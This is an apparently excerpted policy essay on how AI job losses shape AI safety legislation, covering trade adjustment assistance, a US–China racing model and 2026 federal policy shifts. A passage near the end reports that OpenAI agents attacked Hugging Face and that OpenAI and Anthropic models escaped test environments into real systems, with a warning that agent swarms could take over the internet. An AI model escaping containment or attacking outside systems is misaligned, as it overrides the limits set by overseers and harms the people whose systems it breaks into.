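Bills on AI layoffs could displace bills on catastrophic risk, because legislatures have limited time for hearings and a member who has just voted for a layoffs bill may feel that AI has been dealt with. Industry lobbyists could encourage this by accepting a mild workplace rule in the hope of avoiding a strict one on frontier models. But job bills could also help safety legislation. They bring unions into debates about AI, force the industry to contest several issues at once, and can make a testing requirement look moderate.

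California is the best case for studying this, and it supports both accounts. Its legislature passed the safety bill, SB 53, and the jobs bill, SB 7, in the same session, so the jobs bill didn't use up the time or votes that the safety bill needed. But Newsom may have found it easier to sign SB 53 because he could refuse the industry's critics SB 7, or he may have judged each bill separately. One governor's decisions on two bills are too little evidence to show which account is right.

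New York offers a little more evidence against crowding out. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier model safety law, in 2025 and a data center moratorium in 2026, so regulating one part of the industry didn't stop it from regulating another. But the safety law came first, and a legislature that started with data centers might have been less interested in frontier models afterwards.

If any issues are crowding out AI safety, they are more likely to be child safety and electricity than jobs. Hall found that state AI bills focused especially on child safety and schools. According to McGuireWoods, legislators across all 50 states introduced more than 200 bills on data centers in 2025 and enacted over 40. In Congress, a Republican majority wary of regulation has mostly blocked both workplace bills and strict safety bills, so neither could have done much to crowd out the other.

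Sanders and Casar show that the same politicians can campaign on both job losses and catastrophic risk. Earlier in 2026, Casar urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stood with working people, and a few months later he sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. Campaigning on jobs gave them an audience for warnings about catastrophe. It may also have made the bill harder for Republicans to support, since the bill came from politicians who also wanted to take half of the AI companies' stock.

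Colorado could offer a good test of whether bills on AI layoffs displace bills on frontier AI. It normally limits each legislator to five bills a year, so a legislator who introduces one on AI layoffs has one fewer for other subjects. Researchers could check whether those legislators dropped bills on frontier AI or on unrelated subjects such as roads. Comparing states that passed job bills with states that didn't would be a poor test, because a legislature that likes regulation will tend to pass both kinds of bill. In Congress, the committee chairs who take over in January will make a similar choice when they decide which AI bills to hear first.

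## Whether compensation calms the backlash

Congress could respond to AI job losses by paying the people who lose work, without restricting the technology. It took this approach to trade from 1962 to 2022, when the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered money and training to workers who had lost their jobs to imports, partly so that voters would tolerate lower tariffs. The program's record gives some idea of whether similar payments would calm a backlash against AI.

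### Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1954 David McDonald, the president of the United Steelworkers, put the first major proposal to help workers displaced by trade to a presidential commission, which voted it down 16 to 1, according to Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). John F. Kennedy introduced a similar bill in the Senate and later made the idea part of his presidential campaign, which helped him win organized labor's endorsement. Congress adopted the idea in 1962 as part of a bargain for lower tariffs.

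To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. The program then topped up their unemployment insurance to as much as 75 percent of their old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in its free training courses. But officials applied such a strict test that they rejected all of the first 26 applications and approved nobody until November 1969.

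Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. It then cut the payments at President Reagan's request. His administration approved fewer than 15 percent of claims in 1981 and 1982, down from 81 percent in 1980. A 2009 expansion covered service workers for the first time and let people draw payments for up to two and a half years while they trained. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

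Most US workers who lost jobs to imports got nothing from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program meant to help them. The China shock may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs, but from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Unions called it "burial insurance", meaning a small payment instead of job protection.

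Help also came slowly. A union, a state agency or a group of at least three workers had to file a petition, and a federal investigator then had to find out why the jobs were lost. The law allowed 40 days for a decision, but the average in 2009 was 153 days (Balcazar and Lee, 2025, *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*).

Researchers disagree about how much the program helped the people it reached. Leibenluft describes a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, which found that after four years participants had almost caught up with other unemployed workers in employment and earnings. They had still lost income overall because of the time they spent in training, and the evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The economist Benjamin Hyman found larger benefits. He compared similar workers who were approved or denied partly by luck, because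 some investigators were more lenient than others. Workers who retrained through the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 in income during the training. Hyman's estimate is more convincing, because people who choose to enroll may differ from those who don't, and four years may be too short to see the benefits of training.

Wage insurance looks especially promising. One program paid workers over 50 part of the difference when they took a lower-paying job. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that the program raised earnings by $18,000 over four years. It also brought in more revenue than it cost.

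### Whether the help changed votes

*Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) used workers' applications for government help to measure how many jobs each American county had lost to foreign competition, and compared those losses with the change in President George W. Bush's vote between 2000 and 2004. Voters punished Bush more for these losses than for other job losses, but they punished him less for them where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help.

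Job losses from trade lowered Bush's national vote share by about 0.2 percentage points, according to a passage by Margalit that the political science site Good Authority quotes, so even perfect compensation could have gained him little nationally. In the hardest-hit counties, they lowered his share by more than 4 points. In Wisconsin, which Bush narrowly lost, the effect was larger than the swing he needed to win.

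Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found a similar pattern in *Trump and trade* (2021). Donald Trump did worse in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election where the program had approved more claims, though Leibenluft describes the effects as modest. The primary result can't simply reflect gratitude to the Democrats, who held the presidency, because those voters were choosing among Republicans.

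Neither study can rule out that places with many approvals differed in other ways, such as which industries were shrinking. Balcazar and Lee largely avoid this problem by studying delays. The agency assigned petitions to investigators mainly by workload, and some investigators were habitually much slower than others, so it was mostly luck whether a town's laid-off workers got a slow one. Balcazar and Lee estimated the usual speed of 192 investigators and averaged it over each county's petitions. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, an extra delay of about 100 days raised the Republican vote share in 2016 by 2.8 points relative to 2008, or 3 points relative to 2012. The effect was similar whether investigators eventually approved or rejected the claims.

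This comparison is between fast and slow help, so it doesn't show that a slow program is worse than none. It is also unclear whether the delays turned people against trade. Union members in affected places became more likely to disapprove of the president, but their views on import limits and immigration didn't clearly change. They may just have been angry at the government for promising help and then delaying it.

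The finding most relevant to AI comes from Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc's *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*. Counties with a history of successful claims for compensation made fewer requests for protection from imports, after accounting for the size of the trade shock. Rejected claims were not linked to fewer requests. The same pattern appeared within the steel industry, which often asks for protection. This is a correlation, but it suggests that compensation replaced some of the demand for protection.

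### Benefit cuts and Brexit

Britain did roughly the opposite of compensating people. Starting in 2010, a Conservative-led government cut welfare spending in local districts by 23.4 percent per person in real terms over five years. The cuts ranged from 6.2 to 46.3 percent across districts, and the poorest areas lost the most.

Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, used elections from 2000 to 2015 to compare support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP) in districts with larger and smaller cuts. UKIP was then the only significant party committed to leaving the European Union. It began to gain in the harder-hit districts after the cuts took effect, and Fetzer estimates that the cuts raised its vote share by 3.5 to 11.9 points. Fetzer also followed individuals in a survey of 40,000 households. People who lost benefits, such as social housing tenants whom the government judged to have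 a spare bedroom, became more likely to support UKIP and Leave, and to think that public officials didn't care about them.

Fetzer calculates that Leave's share of the 2016 referendum vote could easily have been 6 points lower without the cuts. The Independent's *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof* objects that Fetzer mostly measured support for UKIP rather than for Leave, and that the largest estimate comes from local elections. The criticism is fair, because some UKIP voters would have voted Leave anyway. Fetzer replied in LSE's *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019) that about 35 of Leave's 52 points came from lifelong opponents of the EU, and that 6 to 11 of the other 17 came from protest against austerity. These estimates are rough, but Leave won by only 3.8 points, so even at the low end, a third of those 6 points going to Remain instead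 would have reversed the result.

Fetzer's study is good evidence that cutting benefits can contribute to a backlash, but weaker evidence that new payments would calm one, since people may resent losing a benefit more than they appreciate gaining one.

### What money doesn't replace

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?* reports a less encouraging finding from Jane Gingrich's 2019 work, that benefits seemed to have little effect on how voters exposed to automation voted. Automation can reduce both people's income and their status. Losing income moves them to the left and losing status moves them to the populist right, but benefits replace only the income.

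Gingrich and Margalit could both be right. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining to people who had lost jobs to imports. General welfare spending reaches many people for many reasons, and voters may not connect it with automation.

*On Paying Workers to Stop Working* also supports the point about status. It reports three survey experiments with more than 7,500 Americans, many of whom resisted giving up their jobs even for full compensation. They were more willing to halve their hours than to stop working. But people in occupations threatened by automation or offshoring identified less with their jobs, so those most likely to need a payment may also be the most willing to accept one.

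### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both suggested ways to share the gains from AI, which Andrew Hall summarizes in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. In October 2025, Anthropic suggested sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and an Automation Adjustment Assistance program modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay, a national public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and a robot tax. Sam Altman compared the scale of OpenAI's package to that of the New Deal.

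Deciding who qualifies for AI adjustment assistance would be difficult, as it was for the trade program, and probably more so. Trade investigators could ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Establishing that AI caused a layoff is much harder, and the young people whom employers never hired have no layoff to investigate. Leibenluft therefore thinks most help should be available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. That would also avoid giving a well-paid professional displaced by AI more generous help than a low-wage worker who lost a job for another reason.

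A public wealth fund that paid everyone would avoid the question of who qualifies, but each person might get very little. If a fund held $1 trillion and paid out 4 percent a year, the $40 billion would come to about $150 for each of the roughly 270 million American adults. Limiting the payments to 2 million displaced workers would raise them to $20,000 each, but would require deciding who counts as displaced.

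The shorter week fits people's apparent preference for working less over not working at all. But cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours at the same weekly pay raises the cost of each hour by 25 percent. Unless AI raised hourly output by as much, employers would have more reason to replace staff.

### Hall's objections

Hall doubts that these offers can work, because the powerful have rarely granted a major social contract before the public demanded one. President Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from politicians with more radical plans, such as Huey Long. Trade Adjustment Assistance is a partial counterexample, since Congress created it decades before the China shock. But it helped nobody for its first seven years, and displaced workers were too weak to defend it from later cuts. The best reply to Hall is that an early plan can still help the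 people who fight for it later. Hall partly agrees, arguing that governments in a crisis use whatever ideas are available and that researchers should prepare better ones now.

Hall also thinks the companies lack legitimacy, because they expect to cause the disruption and want to keep their position afterwards. Hall calls their proposals "enlightened absolutism applied to economic policy". OpenAI's president was also among the largest donors to a super PAC network that wants light regulation, which can't help. But a good proposal can still succeed when the public distrusts whoever suggested it. If Congress held hearings, bargained with unions and passed a law creating a wealth fund, the fund's authority would come from Congress, and the companies would have to pay even if they had changed their minds.

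Hall expects real job losses to produce demands far beyond anything the companies have offered, such as bans on AI in particular industries, a requirement for workers' consent to automation, and much heavier taxes. There were early signs of this by June 2026, when Bernie Sanders wanted to take half of the AI companies' stock even though unemployment was low. The strongest reply is Kim and Pelc's results, which suggest that people ask for less protection once help has reached them. A program already paying people when layoffs rose might keep their demands from growing, but it would have to be much faster than the trade program was.

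Hall would prefer that the companies commit now to sharing profits and compensating displaced workers automatically if unemployment reaches a set level. If the agreement were legally binding, the companies couldn't abandon it once they no longer needed the public's consent. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, so the share of young adults with a job would be a better trigger.

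### What compensation would do to AI safety law

Compensation could reduce support for reckless laws. Someone who has wage insurance and a new job has less reason to demand an industry-wide ban on AI, or to support a politician who blames immigrants. Legislators would then have more time to write careful rules. Compensation would do less to calm opposition to data centers, which is mostly about water, electricity and local disruption.

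The same payments could also weaken support for useful restrictions. Supporters of Trade Adjustment Assistance wanted it to make free trade acceptable, and Leibenluft observes that the program became an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented job losses. For example, the government failed to use special safeguards against a sudden surge in Chinese imports. A generous program for workers displaced by AI could similarly give Congress an excuse not to restrict frontier developers. Unions would have less reason to campaign for limits on AI, and safety groups could lose some of their most useful allies.

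California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act passed without much anger over jobs. But a long pause in frontier AI or a ban on superintelligence would need far more public pressure, and fear of losing jobs could be an important part of it.

Congress might also use compensation to win votes for weaker safety rules. In 1974 and 2002 it expanded adjustment assistance as part of deals that made trade agreements easier to pass. An AI bill could pay displaced workers and, in return for industry support, override state laws on frontier AI. Safety advocates who favor compensation would therefore do well to insist that the same law require testing and incident reporting, because there might be much less public anger to help them pass those requirements later.

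## Whether job losses feed a race with China

A politician who doesn't want to compensate displaced workers or restrict AI companies can blame another country. Many members of Congress blamed China when Chinese imports closed factories in their districts. Their response is the best evidence of how job losses at home can change foreign policy.

### How the China shock changed Congress

The China shock changed how sitting members of Congress voted, as well as how the public voted. In *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, Feigenbaum and Hall (2015) studied the House of Representatives between 1990 and 2010. Members whose districts suffered more from Chinese imports became more protectionist on trade bills, but their votes on other bills didn't change. The effect was strongest among members most at risk of losing their seats. Yet the harder-hit districts were no more likely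 to vote out their representatives, which suggests that protectionist votes helped members keep their seats. Autor and colleagues did find Republican gains in exposed districts, but only from 2010, at the end of this period.

Kleinberg and Fordham (2013), in *The Domestic Politics of Trade and Conflict*, looked at measures that criticized Chinese policies or treated China as a security threat, because a vote for furniture tariffs can be cast without hostility to China. Members of Congress were more likely to support these measures if local industries competed with Chinese imports, and less likely if local industries exported to China. Zhang, Kuk and Seligsohn (2017), in *From Tiananmen to Outsourcing*, found that after 2003, members from districts hit harder by import competition voted against China more often than others of the same party and ideology. Import competition had not predicted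 opposition to China in earlier votes on its trade status, when critics seem to have cared more about human rights. Feigenbaum and Hall could easily have missed this shift, because they combined votes on China's conduct with all other non-trade votes.

In *The partisan divide in U.S. congressional communications after the China shock*, Kuk, Seligsohn and Zhang (2022) analyzed press releases from members of Congress and found that Republicans in districts hit hard by the losses criticized China more than other Republicans did. They found no such difference among Democrats. Democrats had long been skeptical of free trade and could treat China as one more example of its harms. Republican leaders wanted freer trade, so a Republican whose district was losing factories needed an explanation that didn't blame trade.

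Blaming Chinese cheating let Republicans answer worried voters without having to decide how to compensate them, as the three researchers wrote for Good Authority. The complaint was partly true. Zhang told the University of Kansas news service in *Use of ‘China bashing’ rhetoric reveals partisan divide, study finds* (2022) that China had broken some of its trade commitments. But so had Canada and Mexico, and few politicians called them a threat to national security.

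Voters may not have been the main cause of this hostility. In *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.‑China Free Trade*, Leung (2025) used language models to sort 58,960 financial filings in which American-listed companies mentioned China, then matched the companies to the legislators they lobbied and to those legislators' statements in Congress between 2001 and 2022. When companies complained of Chinese discrimination or stolen intellectual property, the legislators they lobbied became more critical of trade with China. The effect was as strong in safe seats as in competitive ones, and lobbying by companies from other states had a far larger effect than lobbying by local ones. If legislators had mainly been responding to angry voters, we would expect stronger effects in competitive seats and from local companies. Companies may have chosen to lobby legislators who were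 already turning against China, although Leung accounted for the legislators' earlier statements.

Congress can affect foreign policy without passing a law. In 2005, Senators Charles Schumer and Lindsey Graham proposed a 27.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods unless China stopped holding down its currency's value. They twice postponed a vote while the Bush administration pressed Beijing. The bill died in committee, but it gave the administration a threat to bargain with.

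Job losses turn legislators against China in some countries but not others. *Strong Businesses and Weak Politicians* (Leung, 2024) describes research on France, where legislators from regions hurt by Chinese imports moved left on economic policy and became more supportive of regulation and the welfare state. In Brazil, legislators from affected areas took a more negative view of economic ties with China, as many American legislators had.

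### Finding a foreign culprit for AI

Chinese factories took business from American ones, but AI mostly moves work to software that American companies own. An accountant who loses a job to a chatbot made in San Francisco therefore has no obvious reason to be angry at China. In the experiment by Baccini and colleagues, layoffs caused by new technology also provoked a weaker reaction than layoffs caused by offshoring. For AI layoffs to turn voters against China, someone would have to link the layoffs to China.

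Leung argues that blaming foreigners works best when they have done something deliberate, such as stealing a design or manipulating a currency. Steve Bannon already accuses China of stealing American technology. But that theft would mainly hurt the AI companies, and wouldn't explain why a business that uses their AI laid off its accountants. Blaming China for job losses would be more convincing if American employers started replacing staff with cheap Chinese models or robots, because a Chinese company would then profit from the layoffs.

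Some politicians will have a motive to blame China anyway. A Republican whose donors invest in AI and whose voters fear it is in much the same position as free-trade Republicans were in 2005. Criticizing China would let such a politician sound concerned about lost jobs without restricting the donors' products. Blaming China for job losses had not become a major theme by the 2026 midterms, when candidates mostly attacked data centers and American billionaires. So far, politicians have brought up China more to argue against restricting AI than to explain job losses.

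### China as a reason not to restrict AI

The Trump administration argues that the United States would lose its lead over China if it regulated AI, and this argument is harder to dismiss in military terms. McGuire expects the side with the better AI model to have a decisive advantage in future wars. During the American operations in Iran, the admiral in charge said that AI had cut the time to identify targets from hours or days to seconds. McGuire says all other national security priorities depend on keeping the American lead in AI. Yet he also wants the government to test models before release, so someone can value the lead and still support regulation.

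The argument is stronger against some restrictions than others. A two-year pause in training frontier models could let a rival catch up if it didn't pause too. Reporting dangerous incidents to the government would hardly slow anyone down, and wage insurance for displaced workers wouldn't slow development at all. AI companies have an interest in blurring these differences, because a general fear of China protects them even from rules that would barely slow them down.

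People who make this argument also often assume that China puts no limits on its own AI. Scanlon (2026) says in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that this assumption is common in Washington but that the reality is "far more complicated", because Beijing is worried about unemployment too.

### What Sanders, Bannon and McGuire want

People who want tougher rules on AI disagree about how to deal with China. At the September assembly in Washington, Bernie Sanders called on President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon spoke next and wanted to cut China off from American AI before turning to regulation at home. Curi quotes him as saying, "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

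| | Policy toward China | Policy at home | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | A treaty to pause advanced AI | A ban on superintelligence | China signing the treaty and keeping to it |
| Bannon | No access to American chips or AI technology | Tougher restrictions, after cutting off China | Stopping smuggling and theft |
| McGuire | The largest possible American lead | Testing before release and a wider sharing of the gains | A lead long enough to allow time for testing |

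Sanders and Bannon agree more on exports than their speeches suggest, since Sanders's data center bill would also restrict some exports of AI computing equipment. But following Bannon's plan first would make Sanders's treaty difficult to negotiate. If the United States had just cut off China's supply of chips, Beijing might see a proposed pause as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

A different problem with McGuire's plan is that a lead over China helps safety only if the government is willing to slow down and use it. A one-year lead gives the United States up to a year to test its models and fix their flaws before China catches up. But an official who thinks the lead should always be as large as possible will never want to give up any of it for that work.

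### A simple model of racing

Suppose the United States and China must each choose to either race, cutting safety efforts to keep up, or develop AI carefully. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each result is for each country, with the American score first.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries are careful, each scores 3. But if China is careful, the United States can score 4 by racing and taking the lead. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, because it scores 1 instead of the 0 it would get for falling behind. The same is true for China, so both countries race and score 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

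Suppose anger over job losses leads Congress to slow AI development, and neither country can check what the other is doing. The United States is now careful, but China still does better by racing, so the American score falls from 1 to 0. Opponents of regulation warn about this situation, and within this model they are right.

Verification changes the result. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a country that secretly races, early enough for the other country to start racing too, the cheater scores 4 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 2.5. The country it tried to cheat averages 0.5.

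| With inspections | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **US races** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Cheating no longer pays when the other country is careful, since 2.5 is less than 3. More generally, if inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p*, the cheater's average score is

4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

This is below 3 whenever *p* is more than one third, so the inspections don't have to be perfect.

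Inspections don't guarantee cooperation either. If each country expects the other to race, both will still race, because racing then yields 1 and being careful yields only 0.5. With these numbers, a country should be careful only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. An American slowdown could help once there are inspections, because it would give China a reason to expect the United States to be careful, which would make being careful China's best choice too. Backlash over job losses could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even though it hurt the United States without inspections.

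An agreement with China to slow down AI works only if the United States can start racing again when inspectors catch China cheating. A permanent ban that Congress couldn't quickly lift would remove the penalty for cheating. But China also has to believe that the American slowdown will last as long as China complies. If Chinese officials expect American voters to lose interest in AI within a year, they have little reason to slow down in return.

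The model's result depends heavily on the scores. If Chinese leaders thought that racing was likely to produce an AI system nobody could control, they would score racing below 3 even when the United States was careful, and might not need inspections to choose caution. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although American companies are racing each other too. It covers only the development of frontier AI, not limits on its use at work.

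### How China handles its own job losses

China's government wants companies to adopt AI quickly but fears mass unemployment. In its "AI Plus" policy, China's cabinet (State Council, 2025) called for faster adoption in nearly every industry through 2035. According to Scanlon, the initiative aims for 70 percent adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Youth unemployment reached a record 18.9 percent in August 2025 and was still 16.9 percent in March 2026. A weak economy and a long property crisis explain at least some of this, and nobody knows how much AI has added.

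Chinese citizens can't vote out their government, but officials still fear protests and strikes. Scanlon describes an unspoken bargain in which people accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards. When taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against the technology company Baidu's robotaxis in mid-2024, the authorities stopped approving new vehicles and froze the service's expansion to other cities for several months. An industry representative told Scanlon that the delivery company Meituan had limited its use of driverless vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers.

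Courts have protected some workers as well. A Beijing company replaced an employee with an automated system, and in 2025 a court ruled that this was not a valid reason for dismissal. The company should first have tried to renegotiate the employee's contract, offer retraining or find the employee another position. Beijing's labor bureau then published the decision as a model for similar cases. An American employer would rarely face such a rule, since most American workers have no general protection against dismissal.

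The rulings haven't ended layoffs or the fear of them. Pak reported in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (August 2026) that workers remained vulnerable because top leaders were pushing AI in a sluggish economy. In *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026), Chan and Fu describe Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues.

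National policy has also started to deal with displacement. An employment plan for 2026 to 2030 orders officials to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys, as The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs* reports. On October 23, 2026, the State Council's General Office published guidelines with 18 tasks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The text in ifeng's *国务院办公厅发文* (2026) includes these measures:

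- Companies should use AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.
- Officials should be cautious about how widely and quickly AI spreads in industries that employ many people.
- Officials reviewing certain AI projects that could eliminate many jobs should assess that risk before approving them.
- Companies introducing AI on a large scale should consider a "buffer period", with advance notice to affected workers and help in moving to new jobs.

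The guidelines also call for paying eligible workers their unemployment insurance in full and on time, and for acting against the misuse of algorithms to manage staff, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. Many of these ideas resemble demands American unions have made. An American company can't easily argue that giving notice of AI layoffs would let China get ahead when China's government recommends giving notice. But the guidelines only encourage companies to give notice, while California's SB 951 would have required it.

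Much of the document is about creating jobs with AI, and Beijing still seems to prioritize growth over preventing job losses. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, says in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that advancing AI adoption and capability appears to be the higher priority for now. Officials can wait to see how many jobs disappear and tighten the rules later.

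China's fear of unemployment therefore makes a mutual slowdown in the use of AI at work more likely than a mutual slowdown in its development. Each government can protect drivers or clerks without getting the other's permission or sending inspectors. A pause in training frontier models would require inspections and a reason for Beijing to give up its chance of catching up, and the October guidelines contain no such reason. Even people in China who expect enormous job losses don't necessarily want slower progress. Cai Fang, probably the country's best-known labor economist, said in February 2026 that AI would increasingly replace all human jobs. Cai proposed more social spending, a possible basic income, and subsidies for work such as the performing arts and for businesses such as bookstores.

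## Why US federal policy swung in 2026

China adjusted its policy on AI and jobs gradually, but US policy on AI risk changed direction within weeks. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Fifteen days later he announced a safety accord with six AI companies. Some of the more pessimistic forecasts expect anger over lost jobs to make policy erratic. If they are right, there should be evidence that this anger contributed to the reversal.

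### Preemption

The longest-running federal dispute about AI is over preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also wanted it. Senators first cut the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it.

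That count overstates the opposition to the ban. Democrats were united against it, and the Republican majority was so small that a handful of dissenters could defeat the ban (The Markup, 2025). Once it was sure to lose, other Republicans had little reason to be seen voting for it.

The dissenters argued that the ban would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and take power away from the states. Opposition extended beyond the Teamsters union to the NAACP, a civil rights group, and the National Association of Evangelicals. The vote came a year before AI agents broke into outside computer systems, so opposition to the industry's plans didn't depend on a security scare.

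The White House tried again within six months. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, December 11, 2025), Trump told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so the plan still needed Congress. In a framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The framework also proposed help for workers who need AI training, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, so worries about jobs had at least some influence on the text. Republicans still weren't united. Senator Marsha Blackburn had introduced her own sweeping AI bill, according to the law firm Steptoe.

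Supporters of preemption in Congress then began offering more in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years. A safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws but also put a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Federal power over frontier AI is much closer to what safety groups want than the broadband money that supporters of preemption offered the states in 2025.

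### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

Before the summer break-ins, Trump had already changed course on testing AI models. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was apparently very good at finding security flaws in software. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. On May 5 the administration announced that several developers had agreed to let it examine their models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

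On May 21, Trump was due to sign an executive order formalizing such reviews, and technology executives planned to attend. He cancelled the signing, saying, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed a version of the order on June 2 without a ceremony. It lets the government check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

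An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites a consultant who said Trump put off signing that draft after objections from the industry, including from Sacks. Trump gave China as the reason for the delay. A security scare seems to have prompted the order, with no visible role for unemployment, and company lobbying probably weakened it.

### From the break-ins to the accord

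In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and entered real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Researchers had left these companies over safety before. It was new, however, for key people still working at Anthropic to agree publicly (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

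Their chief executive, Dario Amodei, went nearly as far on September 12, when he called for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed pacing development and asked the government to help with international coordination. AI companies had until then mostly lobbied for lighter rules, but now the heads of two leading developers wanted more oversight. Nvidia's Jensen Huang still thought the risks were overblown.

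Trump replied on September 14 that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Stocks had slipped that morning because investors feared companies might build less.

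*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traces Trump's enthusiasm for AI to factors including the race with China, the construction boom, a rising stock market and the attention of technology executives. Most of these had been present for months, so they explain his position better than the timing of his outburst. The warnings seem to have provoked it by threatening a boom he considered his own. The election may also have contributed. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the campaign.

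On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's safety failures. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but does not specify any.

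The midterms were five weeks away, and an accord would let Republicans say they had done something about AI. But Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Most voters opposed having a data center nearby, so his support for expansion fits poorly with an electoral motive. The companies' interest was clearer, since the accord let them show concern about safety without accepting any legal duty.

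Trump also refused to extend the new caution abroad. Within days of the accord, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If Trump had been mainly worried about layoffs, he would more likely have chosen the labor secretary to lead it.

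In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The accord is compatible with both statements because it is a guardrail but not a regulation.

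The accord had set no dates, so on December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
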